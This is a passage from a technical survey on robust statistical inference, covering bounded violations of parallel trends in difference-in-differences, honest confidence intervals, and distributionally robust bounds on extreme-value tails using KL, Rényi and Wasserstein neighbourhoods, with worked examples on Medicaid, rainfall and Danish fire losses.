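Economists face a similar problem when they estimate the effect of a policy that some places adopt and others do not. A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group's outcome from the change among adopters. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. If some outcome rises by 5.0 among adopters and by 3.0 elsewhere, the estimated effect is 2.0.

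This equals the average effect on the adopters only if the policy had no effect before it began and the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The second condition, called parallel trends, is an extrapolation because nobody observes what would have happened to the adopters without the policy. Researchers often test whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, but Roth and colleagues point out that such tests often miss real differences, and that analysing only the cases that pass introduces its own bias. A researcher who finds a difference may still want to learn something about the policy.

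Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, therefore bound the violation instead of assuming that it is zero. Let $\delta_t$ be the gap that would have opened between the groups by period $t$ without the policy, measured from the last period before it, so that $\delta_0=0$. The estimate for period $t$ equals the true effect plus $\delta_t$, apart from sampling error. Before the policy the effect is zero and the estimates show $\delta_t$ directly. For later periods Rambachan and Roth limit each change in the gap to a multiple $\bar M$ of the largest earlier change:

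$$|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t|\le\bar M\max_{s<0}|\delta_{s+1}-\delta_s|\quad\text{for all } t\ge 0.$$

If the estimate is 2.0, the largest earlier change is 0.5 and the multiple is 1, the effect in the first period after the policy is between 1.5 and 2.5. The range widens by 0.5 on each side with every further period because violations can add up. *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) gives a Medicaid example in which the estimated gain in insurance coverage was 6.18 percentage points, and the conclusion held for multiples up to a value between 1.5 and 2.

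If researchers expect a slow-moving trend rather than separate shocks, they can limit how much the slope of the gap changes from one period to the next. Rambachan and Roth's smoothness class sets this limit at a number $M$, and a variant sets it at a multiple of the largest earlier change in slope. Context may justify other restrictions. For example, if the adopters introduced a second policy that can only have raised the outcome, researchers can require $\delta_t\ge 0$, which narrows the range from 1.5–2.5 to 1.5–2.0.

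The choice between limits on changes and limits on slopes resembles the choice of order for a curve. Suppose the gap was −0.8, −0.5 and 0 in the last three periods before the policy. It grew by 0.3 and then by 0.5, so its slope changed by 0.2. If the estimate is 2.0 in every period after the policy, and sampling error is ignored, the possible effects are:

| Assumption about the gap without the policy | First period | Third period |
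|---|---|---|
| Stays flat (parallel trends) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Changes by at most 0.5 per period | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Continues in a straight line | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope changes by at most 0.2 per period | 1.3 to 1.7 | −0.7 to 1.7 |
| Continues as a quadratic | 1.3 | −0.7 |

Both intervals apply a multiple of 1 to what happened before. By the third period, the limit on changes implies that the policy raised the outcome, but under the limit on slopes the policy could have lowered it.

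Anteneh (2026), in *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, tests the flat, straight and quadratic continuations on data from the earlier periods, takes the simplest one that is not rejected, and reports a single estimate. In Medicaid data the test rejected the flat gap decisively, and the estimated gain in coverage was about six percentage points. Anteneh calls each more flexible continuation a weaker assumption, since a flat gap is a straight line with zero slope. But each continuation still yields one number, and in the table those numbers differ by 2.7 in the third period. Anteneh acknowledges that nobody can test any of the continuations once the policy has begun.

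### Adding sampling error to the worst-case bias

The estimate of 2.0 also has sampling error. Suppose its standard error is 0.3, and the analyst has fixed the largest possible bias at 0.5 in advance. The conventional 95% interval, 1.41 to 2.59, ignores the bias. An honest confidence interval must contain the true effect with at least 95% probability under every violation in the class. The simplest one adds the worst-case bias $\bar B$ to the usual margin:

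$$\hat\beta\pm(\bar B+1.96\,\mathrm{se}).$$

Here that gives $0.5+1.96\times0.3=1.09$ on each side, or 0.91 to 3.09.

This interval is slightly wider than necessary because the factor 1.96 allows for a 2.5% chance of error on each side. If the bias is at its upper limit, the estimate is already too high, and sampling error will hardly ever make it too low by more than the full margin. Almost all of the 5% chance of error can therefore go to one side. Donoho worked out the theory of such intervals in 1994. Their half-length is the standard error times the 95th percentile of $|N(\bar B/\mathrm{se},1)|$, the size of a normal variable with variance 1 whose mean is the worst bias in standard errors. In the example the percentile is 3.31, so the half-length is 0.99 and the interval runs from 1.01 to 2.99. When the bias limit is zero, the percentile is 1.96.

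Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, apply the idea to curves estimated by averaging nearby points or fitting polynomials to them. Using points further away reduces the noise but introduces bias if the curve bends. In a common case, with the amount of smoothing chosen to minimise the largest mean squared error, they find that a 95% confidence interval should extend 2.18 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, to allow for a worst-case bias of half a standard error. The correction is small because the analyst can reduce the bias by using closer points, which is impossible when the bias comes from periods or regions that nobody observed.

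Rambachan and Roth recommend intervals of this kind for the smoothness class. Subtracting a linear continuation of the earlier trend removes bias but adds the sampling error of the estimated slope, and their method also weights the earlier periods to make the interval as short as possible. They recommend a different procedure for the relative-magnitudes class, where the limit of 0.5 is itself an estimate and an interval with a length fixed in advance would have to allow for earlier violations of any size. This procedure tests each candidate effect and keeps those that are consistent with the data under some permitted pattern of violations.

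*Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (Freeman, 2026) shows that honest intervals make small effects hard to detect. Suppose the true effect is 0.9 and the bias is −0.45. The estimate will be about 0.45, the same as with no effect and a bias of +0.45. A test that rarely rejects a true zero must therefore rarely detect this effect. Freeman calls the set of such effects the dead zone and shows that it extends to twice the bias limit, or 1.0 in the example. Detection is still unreliable just beyond the dead zone. With a standard error of 0.3, no honest 5% test can guarantee more than about a 51% chance of detecting an effect of 1.5. More data would reduce the standard error, but the dead zone would shrink only if the bias limit did. Freeman recommends reporting the dead zone's half-width alongside the interval.

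With only a few periods, the standard error is uncertain. Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, addresses this problem in studies that compare one treated place with a weighted average of untreated ones, called donors. The usual procedure uses the same periods to choose the weights and estimate the noise, which makes the fit look better than it is. In Spruk's simulations, its 95% intervals covered the truth only 82% of the time, even when the treated place grew like the donors. Spruk instead chooses the weights on early periods and measures the remaining gap on later ones. The interval then combines the sampling error with the largest bias possible under a limit on the gap's curvature. This interval kept its coverage as long as that limit held and the noise was independent from period to period.

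### Why past violations may not limit later ones

Honest intervals are reliable only if the bias limit holds, and past violations are an uncertain guide to that limit even if the process stays the same. Suppose the changes in the gap, before and after the policy, are independent draws from one continuous distribution. There is then a probability of $1/(n+1)$ that the first change after the policy is larger in size than all $n$ earlier ones. A multiple of 1 therefore fails in that period 25% of the time with three earlier changes and 9% of the time with ten. A post on the World Bank blog Development Impact makes a similar case for long records, on the grounds that they give a difference in trends more time to appear.

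A long record helps less if the process changes when the policy starts. A government's reasons for adopting a policy may also affect the outcome. A state might expand health insurance just as its largest employer closes, or under a new governor who changes several programmes at once. Ten years of earlier data would not reflect such an event, and if the violations in those years were small, a bound based on them would be narrow and wrong.

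Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, object to assuming that past violations always limit later ones. They instead assume that later violations are no worse than earlier ones only if the earlier ones were below a level the analyst set beforehand. Otherwise, later violations could be of any size, and the analyst reports no interval. They reason that an analyst has some argument for expecting parallel trends, and that a large early violation refutes it.

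Mikhaeil and Harshaw illustrate this with Vietnam's 2009 trial, which abolished district councils in some provinces. Before the trial, the trends were nearly parallel for educational and cultural programmes and slightly less so for tap water. Both outcomes passed the test, and their intervals included zero. For agricultural extension centres, the earlier trends were far from parallel, so Mikhaeil and Harshaw gave no estimate. Rambachan and Roth's method would still have produced an interval, probably a wide one. The stricter rule of giving no estimate seems right if the early violation shows that the groups were never comparable. But it doesn't protect against a shock that arrives with the policy, because the earlier trends would pass the test and the interval would be too narrow.

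Untreated places, or donors, also provide evidence because their data cover the same later years. Spruk analyzes each donor as if it had been treated and measures how much its gap bends after the policy date. If the treated place would have behaved like one of the donors without the policy, these placebo results indicate how much curvature to allow. They can reveal a shock that hit many places, but not one confined to the treated place.

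Spruk applied this check to three well-known studies. The estimated effect of reunification on West Germany's economy holds even when more curvature is allowed than any placebo shows, though the margin shrinks if 1990 is left out of the periods used to measure the gap. The estimated effect of terrorism on the Basque economy holds when as much curvature is allowed as most placebos show. The estimated effect of California's Proposition 99, a tobacco-control measure, holds only if curvature is limited to less than most placebos show.

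## Bounding by distance from a fitted model

The bounds so far came from assumptions about shape, such as a convex tail or a limit on a slope. Another approach starts from the fitted model that an analyst would have used anyway and asks how much worse things could be if it is somewhat wrong. The analyst fits a single distribution $Q$, called the baseline, and chooses a measure of distance $D$ and a radius $r$. Every distribution within that radius counts as possible, and the restricted worst case of a loss $L$ is

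$$\sup\{E_P[L(X)]:D(P,Q)\le r\}.$$

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, used this approach with extreme value distributions as baselines. They consider the standard fit a reasonable way to extrapolate, but cite a warning from a textbook by Coles that the usual margins of error for extreme levels are only lower bounds on the uncertainty, because these margins are calculated as if the model were correct. Much of their paper is about the choice of $D$, which affects the far tail more than the radius does.

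### Three measures of distance

Let $R(x)$ be the density of $P$ at $x$ divided by the density of $Q$, so that $R(x)=2$ where $P$ makes an outcome twice as likely as the baseline does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio when outcomes come from $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P,Q)=E_P[\log R(X)]=E_Q[R(X)\log R(X)].$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, a radius of 0.05 allows a fair coin to land heads up to 66% of the time, or the mean of a normal distribution to move by just under a third of a standard deviation.

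The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$ replaces the logarithm with a power:

$$D_\alpha(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log E_Q[R(X)^\alpha].$$

As $\alpha$ falls towards 1, the divergence approaches the KL divergence. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes that $P$ makes much more likely than $Q$ does. The divergence therefore never decreases as $\alpha$ rises, and a neighbourhood with a fixed radius can only shrink.

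Both divergences compare probabilities outcome by outcome and ignore how far apart the outcomes are. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account. Think of $Q$ as a pile of probability that has to be rearranged into $P$, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest possible cost,

$$W(P,Q)=\inf E|X-Y|,$$

over all joint distributions in which $X$ follows $P$ and $Y$ follows $Q$. Moving 1% of the probability by 5 units uses up a radius of 0.05, and so does moving 0.1% of it by 50 units.

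### The worst case for a single event

Suppose the baseline gives some event a probability $p$, and the analyst wants the highest probability $p^*$ that any distribution within a KL radius $r$ gives it. Many distributions give the event probability $p^*$. The one closest to the baseline multiplies its density by the same factor, $p^*/p$, everywhere inside the event, and by $(1-p^*)/(1-p)$ everywhere outside it. This is because $R\log R$ is a convex function, so uneven factors with the same average would only add to the divergence. The worst case is therefore the value of $p^*$ above $p$ that solves

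$$p^*\log\frac{p^*}{p}+(1-p^*)\log\frac{1-p^*}{1-p}=r.$$

A computer solves this easily. Blanchet and Murthy give the corresponding equation for Rényi divergence, and at order 2 it has an explicit solution, $p^*=p+\sqrt{(e^r-1)\,p(1-p)}$. With a radius of 0.05, the two bounds are:

| Baseline probability | Worst case, KL | Worst case, Rényi of order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
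| 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.0082 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0064 | 0.00023 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0036 | 0.0000072 |

Between the third and fourth rows the event becomes a thousand times rarer, but the KL bound falls by a factor of less than 4. For a rare event the second term of the equation is close to $-p^*$, so

$$p^*\approx\frac{r}{\log(p^*/p)-1}.$$

The baseline probability $p$ affects the KL bound only through its logarithm. If an analyst improves the model and the estimated probability of a disaster falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the bound hardly changes. At order 2 the bound is roughly proportional to the square root of $p$, so the same thousandfold drop lowers it by a factor of about 30.

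A small neighbourhood of the fitted model can contain a distribution that raises a probability from one in a million to about 1 in 155, because the two distributions are hard to tell apart with a small sample. Under the pessimistic one, 100 independent draws have a 52% chance of not including the event.

### How heavy the tails become

The KL bound on a probability is loose but finite, whereas the bound on an average loss can be infinite. Suppose the baseline is a Pareto distribution with $P(X>x)=x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$, which has a mean of 1.5. Suppose a 5% weight is then given to a second Pareto distribution, with $P(X>x)=1/x$ and an infinite mean. The KL divergence of the second distribution from the baseline is $2-\log 3=0.90$. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence is at most 5% of that, or 0.045. The mixture is therefore inside the radius of 0.05, but its mean is infinite.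 The same is true for any smaller positive radius, because a small enough weight keeps the mixture inside it and the mean is still infinite.

Blanchet and Murthy prove this more generally. Any KL neighbourhood of an extreme value distribution with a power-law tail, however small, contains distributions whose tails fall only as fast as a power of $\log x$, so the worst-case mean of an uncapped loss is infinite. If the baseline has an exponential tail, the neighbourhood contains distributions whose tails fall at roughly the rate $1/x$. The worst-case mean is then finite, but the variance can be infinite.

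Rényi neighbourhoods of order above 1 exclude the heaviest of these tails. If the baseline has a positive shape parameter $\xi$, Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst-case tail has the shape

$$\xi^*=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\xi.$$

A shape of 0.2 becomes 0.4 at $\alpha=2$ and 1.0 at $\alpha=1.25$, which makes the mean infinite. A smaller radius lowers the bound at every level, but the radius does not appear in the formula, so the bound still falls at the same rate far out in the tail. An exponential tail, with a shape of zero, keeps that shape for every $\alpha$ above 1.

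The analyst therefore has to choose $\alpha$ as well as the radius. Blanchet and Murthy suggest choosing $\alpha$ so that the worst-case shape equals the upper end of the fitted shape's confidence interval, or basing it on expert knowledge of the tail. In their examples they then estimate the radius from the data, which has its own problems. Even order 2 can be too permissive for very heavy tails. McNeil's fits to the Danish fire data had shapes of 0.50 and more. Order 2 doubles these to at least 1, so the worst-case mean of an uncapped fire loss would be infinite.

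#### Rainfall and two simulations

Blanchet and Murthy's first example uses the largest daily rainfall in each of 48 years at a site in south-west England. The fitted extreme value distribution had a shape of 0.107 and a 100-year level, which a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1%, of 98.6 mm, give or take 17.7 mm. With order 2 and a radius of 0.05, the worst-case level was about 132 mm. The yearly chance of exceeding 132 mm is about 1 in 670 under the fitted model and 1 in 100 in the worst case over the neighbourhood.

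The table adds the 1,000-year level and a KL neighbourhood with the same radius, both calculated from the fitted values. The KL neighbourhood contains the Rényi one, so its bounds must be at least as high.

| | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 99 mm | 140 mm |
| Worst case, Rényi of order 2 | 132 mm | 241 mm |
| Worst case, KL | 233 mm | 45,000 mm |

No meteorologist would take 45 metres of rain in a day seriously. The KL class contains it because the definition doesn't refer to rain, and moving a yearly probability of 0.001 even to absurd levels adds little KL divergence. The Rényi bounds are more sensible, but a careful analyst might still believe a higher value. A generalised Pareto fit to the same site's large rainfalls gave a 100-year level of 106.3 mm, plus or minus 40.7 mm, so the interval extends to 147 mm, which is above 132 mm.

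Blanchet and Murthy's second example used 100 values drawn from a Pareto distribution with a shape of one third, so the true quantiles were known. They divided the values into blocks and fitted an extreme value distribution to the largest value in each block. The fitted shape was 0.11 with blocks of 5, 0.22 with blocks of 10, and 0.72 with blocks of 15, which leave only six maxima. They took the fit from blocks of 5 as the baseline and used a radius of 0.8 and an order of 1.5, which triples the shape to 0.33. Their bound was above the true quantiles and above the estimates from the other two block sizes.

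In the last example, standard extreme value analysis fails badly. The data are 2,000 draws from a very heavy Pareto distribution, with 50 added to every value above 5, so that no values fall between 5 and 55. The true 99.9% quantile is about 584. For most block sizes, the 95% confidence interval from the standard fit was far below this. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution above a threshold gave unstable answers too. With the order chosen so that the tail's shape was 1, the worst-case bound was above the true quantile for every block size, although it was very conservative for blocks shorter than 45.

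This success depended on the jump appearing in the data. About 340 of the 2,000 draws would be above 55, so the fitted distribution was visibly wrong and the radius estimated from the data could reflect the error. The method would not have helped in the same way with the hidden hump described earlier, which did not appear in the sample.

### Wasserstein distance and other divergences

Suppose now that the class is a Wasserstein neighbourhood of radius $r$ and the event is $X>x$. We construct the pessimistic distribution by moving probability from below $x$ up to $x$, starting with the nearest because moving it uses the least of the radius, until the radius is used up. When $x$ is far out in the tail, little probability lies nearby, so most of it has to come from near the centre of the distribution, a distance of about $x$. Moving an amount $p^*$ that far uses about $p^*x$ of the radius, so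 the bound is roughly $r/x$.

In *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) prove a general version for power-law baselines. They measure the distance between two outcomes as $|x^s-y^s|$, with $s\ge1$. If $s<1/\xi$, the bound on the probability of exceeding a large $x$ is $r/x^s$, whatever the baseline's shape. With a radius of $r=0.05$ and $s=1$, the probability of exceeding 100 could be about 0.0005 whether the fitted tail falls like $x^{-3}$ or $x^{-5}$.

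They also study the family of f-divergences, defined by $D_f(P,Q)=E_Q[f(R)]$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. KL divergence is the case $f(R)=R\log R$. The table compares several neighbourhoods around a baseline whose shape parameter is 0.2.

| Neighbourhood | Bound on $P(X>x)$ falls like | Raising $x$ from 1,000 to 10,000 divides it by |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | $x^{-5}$ | 100,000 |
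| Chi-squared; Rényi or Hellinger of order 2 | $x^{-2.5}$ | 316 |
| Rényi or Hellinger of order 1.25 | $x^{-1}$ | 10 |
| Wasserstein with $s=1$ | $x^{-1}$ | 10 |
| KL; Jeffreys | $1/\log x$ | 1.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon; triangular discrimination | Does not fall | 1 |

The f-divergences differ because $f$ grows at different rates when $R$ is large. For the Hellinger divergence of order $\alpha$, $f$ grows like $R^\alpha$, so multiplying a tiny probability by a huge factor adds a lot to the divergence. In the last row $f$ grows only in proportion to $R$, so putting a given amount of probability in the tail adds a bounded amount to the divergence, however unlikely the baseline makes that part of the tail. For triangular discrimination, where $f(R)=(R-1)^2/(R+1)$, a radius of 0.05 allows a 4.9% chance of exceeding any level, however high. Such a class may be harmless for questions about the centre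 of a distribution, but it is useless for extrapolation.

Birghila and colleagues applied two of these neighbourhoods to the Danish fires. Their baseline was a generalised Pareto fit above 9.97 million kroner with a shape of 0.49. One class used a Wasserstein radius of 3.2 with $s=1.5$, and the other a Hellinger radius of 0.01 with an order of 2.86. At 200 million kroner, their formulas and fitted values imply these probabilities per fire:

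| | Probability of a loss above 200 million |
|---|---|
| Fitted model | 0.02% |
| Worst case, Hellinger | 0.11% |
| Worst case, Wasserstein | 0.20% |

Birghila and colleagues observe that both worst-case tails are only slightly more conservative than the fitted curve's own confidence intervals, and take this as a sign that misspecification causes no large error here. This inference is weak because they set each radius by measuring the distance between the fitted curve and the same fire records, which contain almost no losses as large as 200 million.

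Wasserstein neighbourhoods also depend on the scale of measurement. If an insurer records the logarithms of losses, the distance between 10 and 20 million becomes the same as that between 100 and 200 million, so the same radius defines a different class. KL and Rényi divergences don't change, because the ratio of two densities is the same on either scale. The analyst must also choose the power $s$, which Birghila and colleagues say the data cannot determine. In their fire example, the bounds were fairly stable across different values of $s$, and the accuracy of the radius mattered more.

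### Outcomes that the baseline rules out

KL neighbourhoods allow very heavy tails, but no neighbourhood of finite radius includes a distribution $P$ that gives positive probability to a region where the baseline gives none. The ratio $R$ is infinite in that region, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The same is true of Rényi divergence with $\alpha$ above 1 and of the chi-squared divergence.

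This matters when the fitted tail has a finite endpoint. One of the generalised Pareto distributions considered earlier for Lam and Mottet's lognormal data had a shape of −0.2 and ended at 4.5. An analyst who used it as a baseline would get a worst-case probability of zero for any value above 4.5, whether the radius was 0.05 or 5, although the true distribution produces such values. Blanchet and Murthy note that this restriction applies to every baseline with a negative shape. Models in their neighbourhoods can put more probability just below the endpoint than the baseline does, but none above it.

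The problem is more severe when the baseline is the list of past observations, each with equal probability. Every member of a KL neighbourhood then only reweights that list. For the Danish fires, no member would include a loss above 263 million kroner, the largest on record, so the class would rule out extrapolation. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object in this way that neighbourhoods based on KL and similar divergences leave out too many relevant distributions. In their numerical test, the Wasserstein neighbourhood gave more realistic pessimistic distributions than one based on a divergence called Burg entropy.

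A Wasserstein neighbourhood can include models that put probability where the baseline has none. The largest fire in McNeil's records has weight 1/2,156, so a radius of 0.05 million kroner is enough to move it from 263 to about 370 million. An analyst who prefers a KL or Rényi neighbourhood should at least choose a baseline with positive density wherever a loss could conceivably fall. The neighbourhood then no longer rules out losses in those places, although with a Rényi neighbourhood the bound can still be very small in regions the baseline makes extremely unlikely.

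### Which errors each neighbourhood guards against

The choice of measure also affects which decisions look fragile. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) compare the measures by worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst-case expected cost rises as the radius increases from zero. (For KL and similar divergences, the rise is proportional to the square root of the radius, so they divide the rise by the square root instead of the radius.) *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) had already derived formulas for the same kinds of neighbourhood.

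For KL the result is

$$\sup E_P[L]\approx E_Q[L]+\sqrt{2r}\times\text{standard deviation of }L\text{ under }Q.$$

The pessimistic distribution raises the probability of each outcome in proportion to how far its cost is above the average, and lowers the probability of cheap outcomes in the same way. A decision is therefore fragile in this sense if its costs vary a lot in either direction. Other neighbourhoods respond to different features of the costs:

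| Neighbourhood | Increase in the worst-case expected cost, for small $r$ | The error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation: absolute changes in probability sum to at most $r$ | $r/2$ × (highest cost − lowest cost) | Too little weight on the single worst outcome |
| "Budgeted": no probability rises by more than a factor of $1+r$ | $r$ × (mean − lowest cost) | Too much weight on the cheapest outcomes |
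| Weight $r$ on the average of the costliest outcomes, $1-r$ on the baseline mean | $r$ × (average of the costliest − mean) | Too little weight on the costly tail |
| Wasserstein | $r$ × steepest slope of the cost | Outcomes somewhat larger or smaller than modelled |

The class in the second row allows only a small proportional increase in any probability, so the pessimistic distribution multiplies nearly all the probabilities by $1+r$ and takes the extra probability from the lowest-cost outcomes. The increase in expected cost therefore depends on how low those costs are, which may be surprising for a worst-case method.

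Gotoh and colleagues show the consequences with a shop that must order stock before it knows demand. Each item costs 2 and sells for 10, unsold items are worthless, and each unit of unmet demand costs an extra 4. They drew 100 demands from a mixture of two exponential distributions, with a mean of 10 for 90% of draws and 100 for the rest. Minimising expected cost under these data gives an order of 24 items, and occasional very high demand gives the costs a long upper tail. A chi-squared neighbourhood raises the order to 44 and shortens that tail, while a budgeted neighbourhood lowers the order to 18 and lengthens the tail. Both orders are minimax for some class around the same baseline, but the order of 18 leaves the shop more exposed to an error in the probability of high demand than the order of 24, which ignores robustness.

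A Wasserstein neighbourhood does not change the order over a large range of radii. For any order between the smallest and largest demand in the data, the steepest slope of the cost is 10 per unit of demand, which is the revenue from one sale. The worst case therefore adds the same amount to the cost of each of these orders and leaves their ranking unchanged.

These formulas describe small departures from the baseline, and a radius of 0.05 is not small for a rare event. Suppose the cost is 1 if a disaster happens and 0 otherwise. When the baseline probability is 0.001, the KL approximation gives a worst case of 0.011, about half the exact value of 0.023. When the baseline probability is one in a million, the approximation gives 0.0003, while the exact value is 0.0064, about twenty times higher. Sensitivity is a reasonable guide to which kind of neighbourhood suits a decision, but finding the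 bound on a rare disaster requires solving the full equation.

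## Setting the size of the class when the data cannot

Each bound so far depended on something the analyst supplied, such as a radius, a multiple of past violations or the order of a derivative. More data of the same kind would not remove the need for this choice. Suppose two models of how a tree's foliage depends on its crown agree for crowns of up to 10 square metres and disagree beyond that, and a forester measures only trees with crowns below 10. Any data set the forester could collect is then equally probable under both models, so a statistical test rejects the first model equally often whichever of the two is true. If the test rejects the first model 5% of the time when it is true, it also rejects it only 5% of the time when the second is true, however many trees are measured. A Bayesian who thought the second model half as likely as the first before seeing the data will still think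 so afterwards.

Tails differ slightly, because a longer record could include values above the present maximum. But the existing record may be weak evidence even against models that would greatly change the estimated risk. If we move 1 in 2,000 of the probability in a model of the Danish fires to losses above 263 million kroner, the largest on record, the 2,156 recorded losses are still about a third as likely as before ($0.9995^{2156}=0.34$). The expected payout on the insurance contract rises by about 0.075 million, more than half of McNeil's price of 0.13 million.

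The data can still show that a class is too small. Armstrong (2025), in *Misspecification in Econometrics*, points out that specification tests often give a lower limit on the size of the misspecification, but that in the problems he reviews the data give no upper limit. He suggests reporting results for a range of sizes, together with the lower limit.

### Why an interval cannot adapt

A confidence interval that is valid over a large class may have to stay long even when the truth is simple. Suppose an estimate is the sum of the true effect, a bias between −0.5 and 0.5, and noise. An effect of 2.0 with no bias produces data with the same distribution as an effect of 1.7 with a bias of 0.3, or any other effect between 1.5 and 2.5 with the bias that brings the sum to 2.0. Under that distribution, a 95% interval must include each of these effects at least 95% of the time, so its average length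 is at least 0.95, even if the bias is zero.

Low (1997) and Armstrong and Kolesár (2018) proved related results for curves that the analyst observes with noise, including near the point of interest. As Armstrong summarises them, an interval that is valid for every curve whose derivative stays within a limit $M$ must have a length that reflects $M$, even when the true curve is much smoother than $M$ allows.

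For example, suppose the true curve is flat at zero, with 100 observations per unit of input and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Another curve is zero except for a triangular bump at the point of interest, 0.25 high with sides of slope 1. The bump covers only about 50 observations and raises most of them by much less than 0.25, so the best 5% test detects the difference between the curves about 27% of the time. A 95% interval that is valid for slopes up to 1 must therefore include 0.25 at least 73% of the time when the curve is flat. If the analyst allows slopes up to 8, a bump 0.5 high is just as hard to detect, so the interval has to reach about twice as far. An analyst who knew that the curve was flat could average the 200 observations within one unit of the point and report a margin of 0.14.

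These results require noise that is at least approximately normal and a class that is convex and symmetric around the baseline. Convex means the average of two permitted curves is also permitted, and symmetric means the mirror image of a permitted curve across the baseline is also permitted. The results apply to intervals, not estimates. Armstrong notes that a single estimator can often be nearly minimax for a wide range of $M$, but the analyst still needs $M$ to state how accurate it is.

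Shape restrictions can break the symmetry. If the curve never falls, the tent is impossible because one of its sides slopes down. To reach 0.25 at the point of interest, the curve would have to stay at or above 0.25 everywhere to the right, and a test with 100 observations there would detect this 80% of the time. However steep the curve is, averages of points to the right are biased upwards and averages of points to the left are biased downwards, so the analyst can build an interval from them without choosing $M$. Concavity can help in a similar way.

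Monotonicity is less useful in extrapolation than in interpolation because there are no observations beyond the point being predicted. A curve that never falls must stay at or above its last observed height, but it can rise without limit. If it is also concave, it must stay at or below its tangent at the edge of the data. For example, if the curve has a height of 20 and a slope of 2 where the data end, its height five units further on must be between 20 and 30.

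Another exception is self-similarity, which rules out curves whose roughness is too hard to detect. Armstrong notes that this condition adds constants that the analyst must also choose without help from the data.

### Radii based on sampling error

Many methods choose the radius from the sample size. *Ordered Risk Minimization* (2023) looks for the smallest class whose worst-case average is at least the true mean with probability $1-\delta$. For a small KL neighbourhood the worst-case mean is about $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations above the baseline mean. The usual one-sided 95% margin is $1.645/\sqrt n$ standard deviations, and equating the two gives

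$$r\approx\frac{1.35}{n}.$$

The radius is 0.0135 with 100 observations and 0.000135 with 10,000. It shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate because it accounts only for error in estimating a fixed distribution. If new building regulations change the distribution of fire losses next year, a radius based on 10,000 observations from before the change will still allow the mean to move by less than 2% of a standard deviation, however large the change is.

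One can also choose the size by trial. *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization* (2023) fits a model to a training set, solves the decision problem for each of several sizes, and keeps the size whose decisions score best on a separate validation set. This is a sensible way to get good average performance under conditions like those in the validation set. But if that set contains no disasters, protection against them will appear only to hurt performance, and the procedure will tend to choose a small class.

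*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) allows for contamination, in which a share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes comes from some other distribution. For the Danish contract, a share of 1% could raise the expected payout per loss by as much as 1.5 million kroner. If the contamination begins only after the data end, no earlier sample can reveal $\varepsilon$.

### Detection error probabilities

Economists who study robust decisions often choose the size by asking which models the available data would have trouble ruling out. Suppose an analyst has $T$ observations and chooses between the baseline $A$ and a pessimistic model $B$ by picking the one that makes the data more likely. Hansen and Sargent describe the two possible mistakes, which are to choose $B$ when $A$ is true and to choose $A$ when $B$ is true. The detection error probability is the average of their probabilities:

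$$p=\tfrac12 P_A(\text{choose }B)+\tfrac12 P_B(\text{choose }A).$$

The detection error probability is the chance of picking the wrong model when using the data to tell the baseline model from the pessimistic model in the class. It is 50% if the data do not help at all and close to zero if the models are easy to tell apart. The analyst widens the class until this probability falls to some target, such as 10%.

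For example, let $A$ be a normal distribution with variance 1, and let $B$ be the same distribution with its mean shifted by $m$. The analyst picks the model whose mean is closer to the sample average, so a mistake happens when the average is off by more than $m/2$ in the wrong direction. The average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt T$, which gives

$$p=\Phi\left(-\frac{m\sqrt T}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The KL divergence between the models is $m^2/2$ per observation. A target of 10% therefore allows the following departures:

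| Observations | Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | KL radius |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.51 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.033 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* explains how Barillas, Hansen and Sargent applied this idea in 2009 to a puzzle about share prices. One well-known model could match the returns on shares only by giving investors a risk-aversion coefficient of around 50, far higher than other evidence suggests. Barillas and colleagues showed that investors with ordinary risk aversion would behave the same way if they feared that their model of economic growth was wrong. In QuantEcon's figures, consumption grows by 0.495% a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5%. A coefficient of 50 corresponds to a pessimistic model with average growth of about 0.37%. With 235 quarters of data, the detection error probability is about 3%. A target of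 10% would lower the pessimistic model's growth only to 0.41%.

The same KL radius can correspond to very different detection error probabilities. With a radius of 0.05 and 100 observations, the detection error probability is about 6% for a shift in a normal mean. A model that raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 1 in 155 has the same divergence, but its detection error probability is 26%, because 100 observations would often include no disaster under either model. For rare events, calculating the detection error probability directly is better than using a radius chosen for the normal case.

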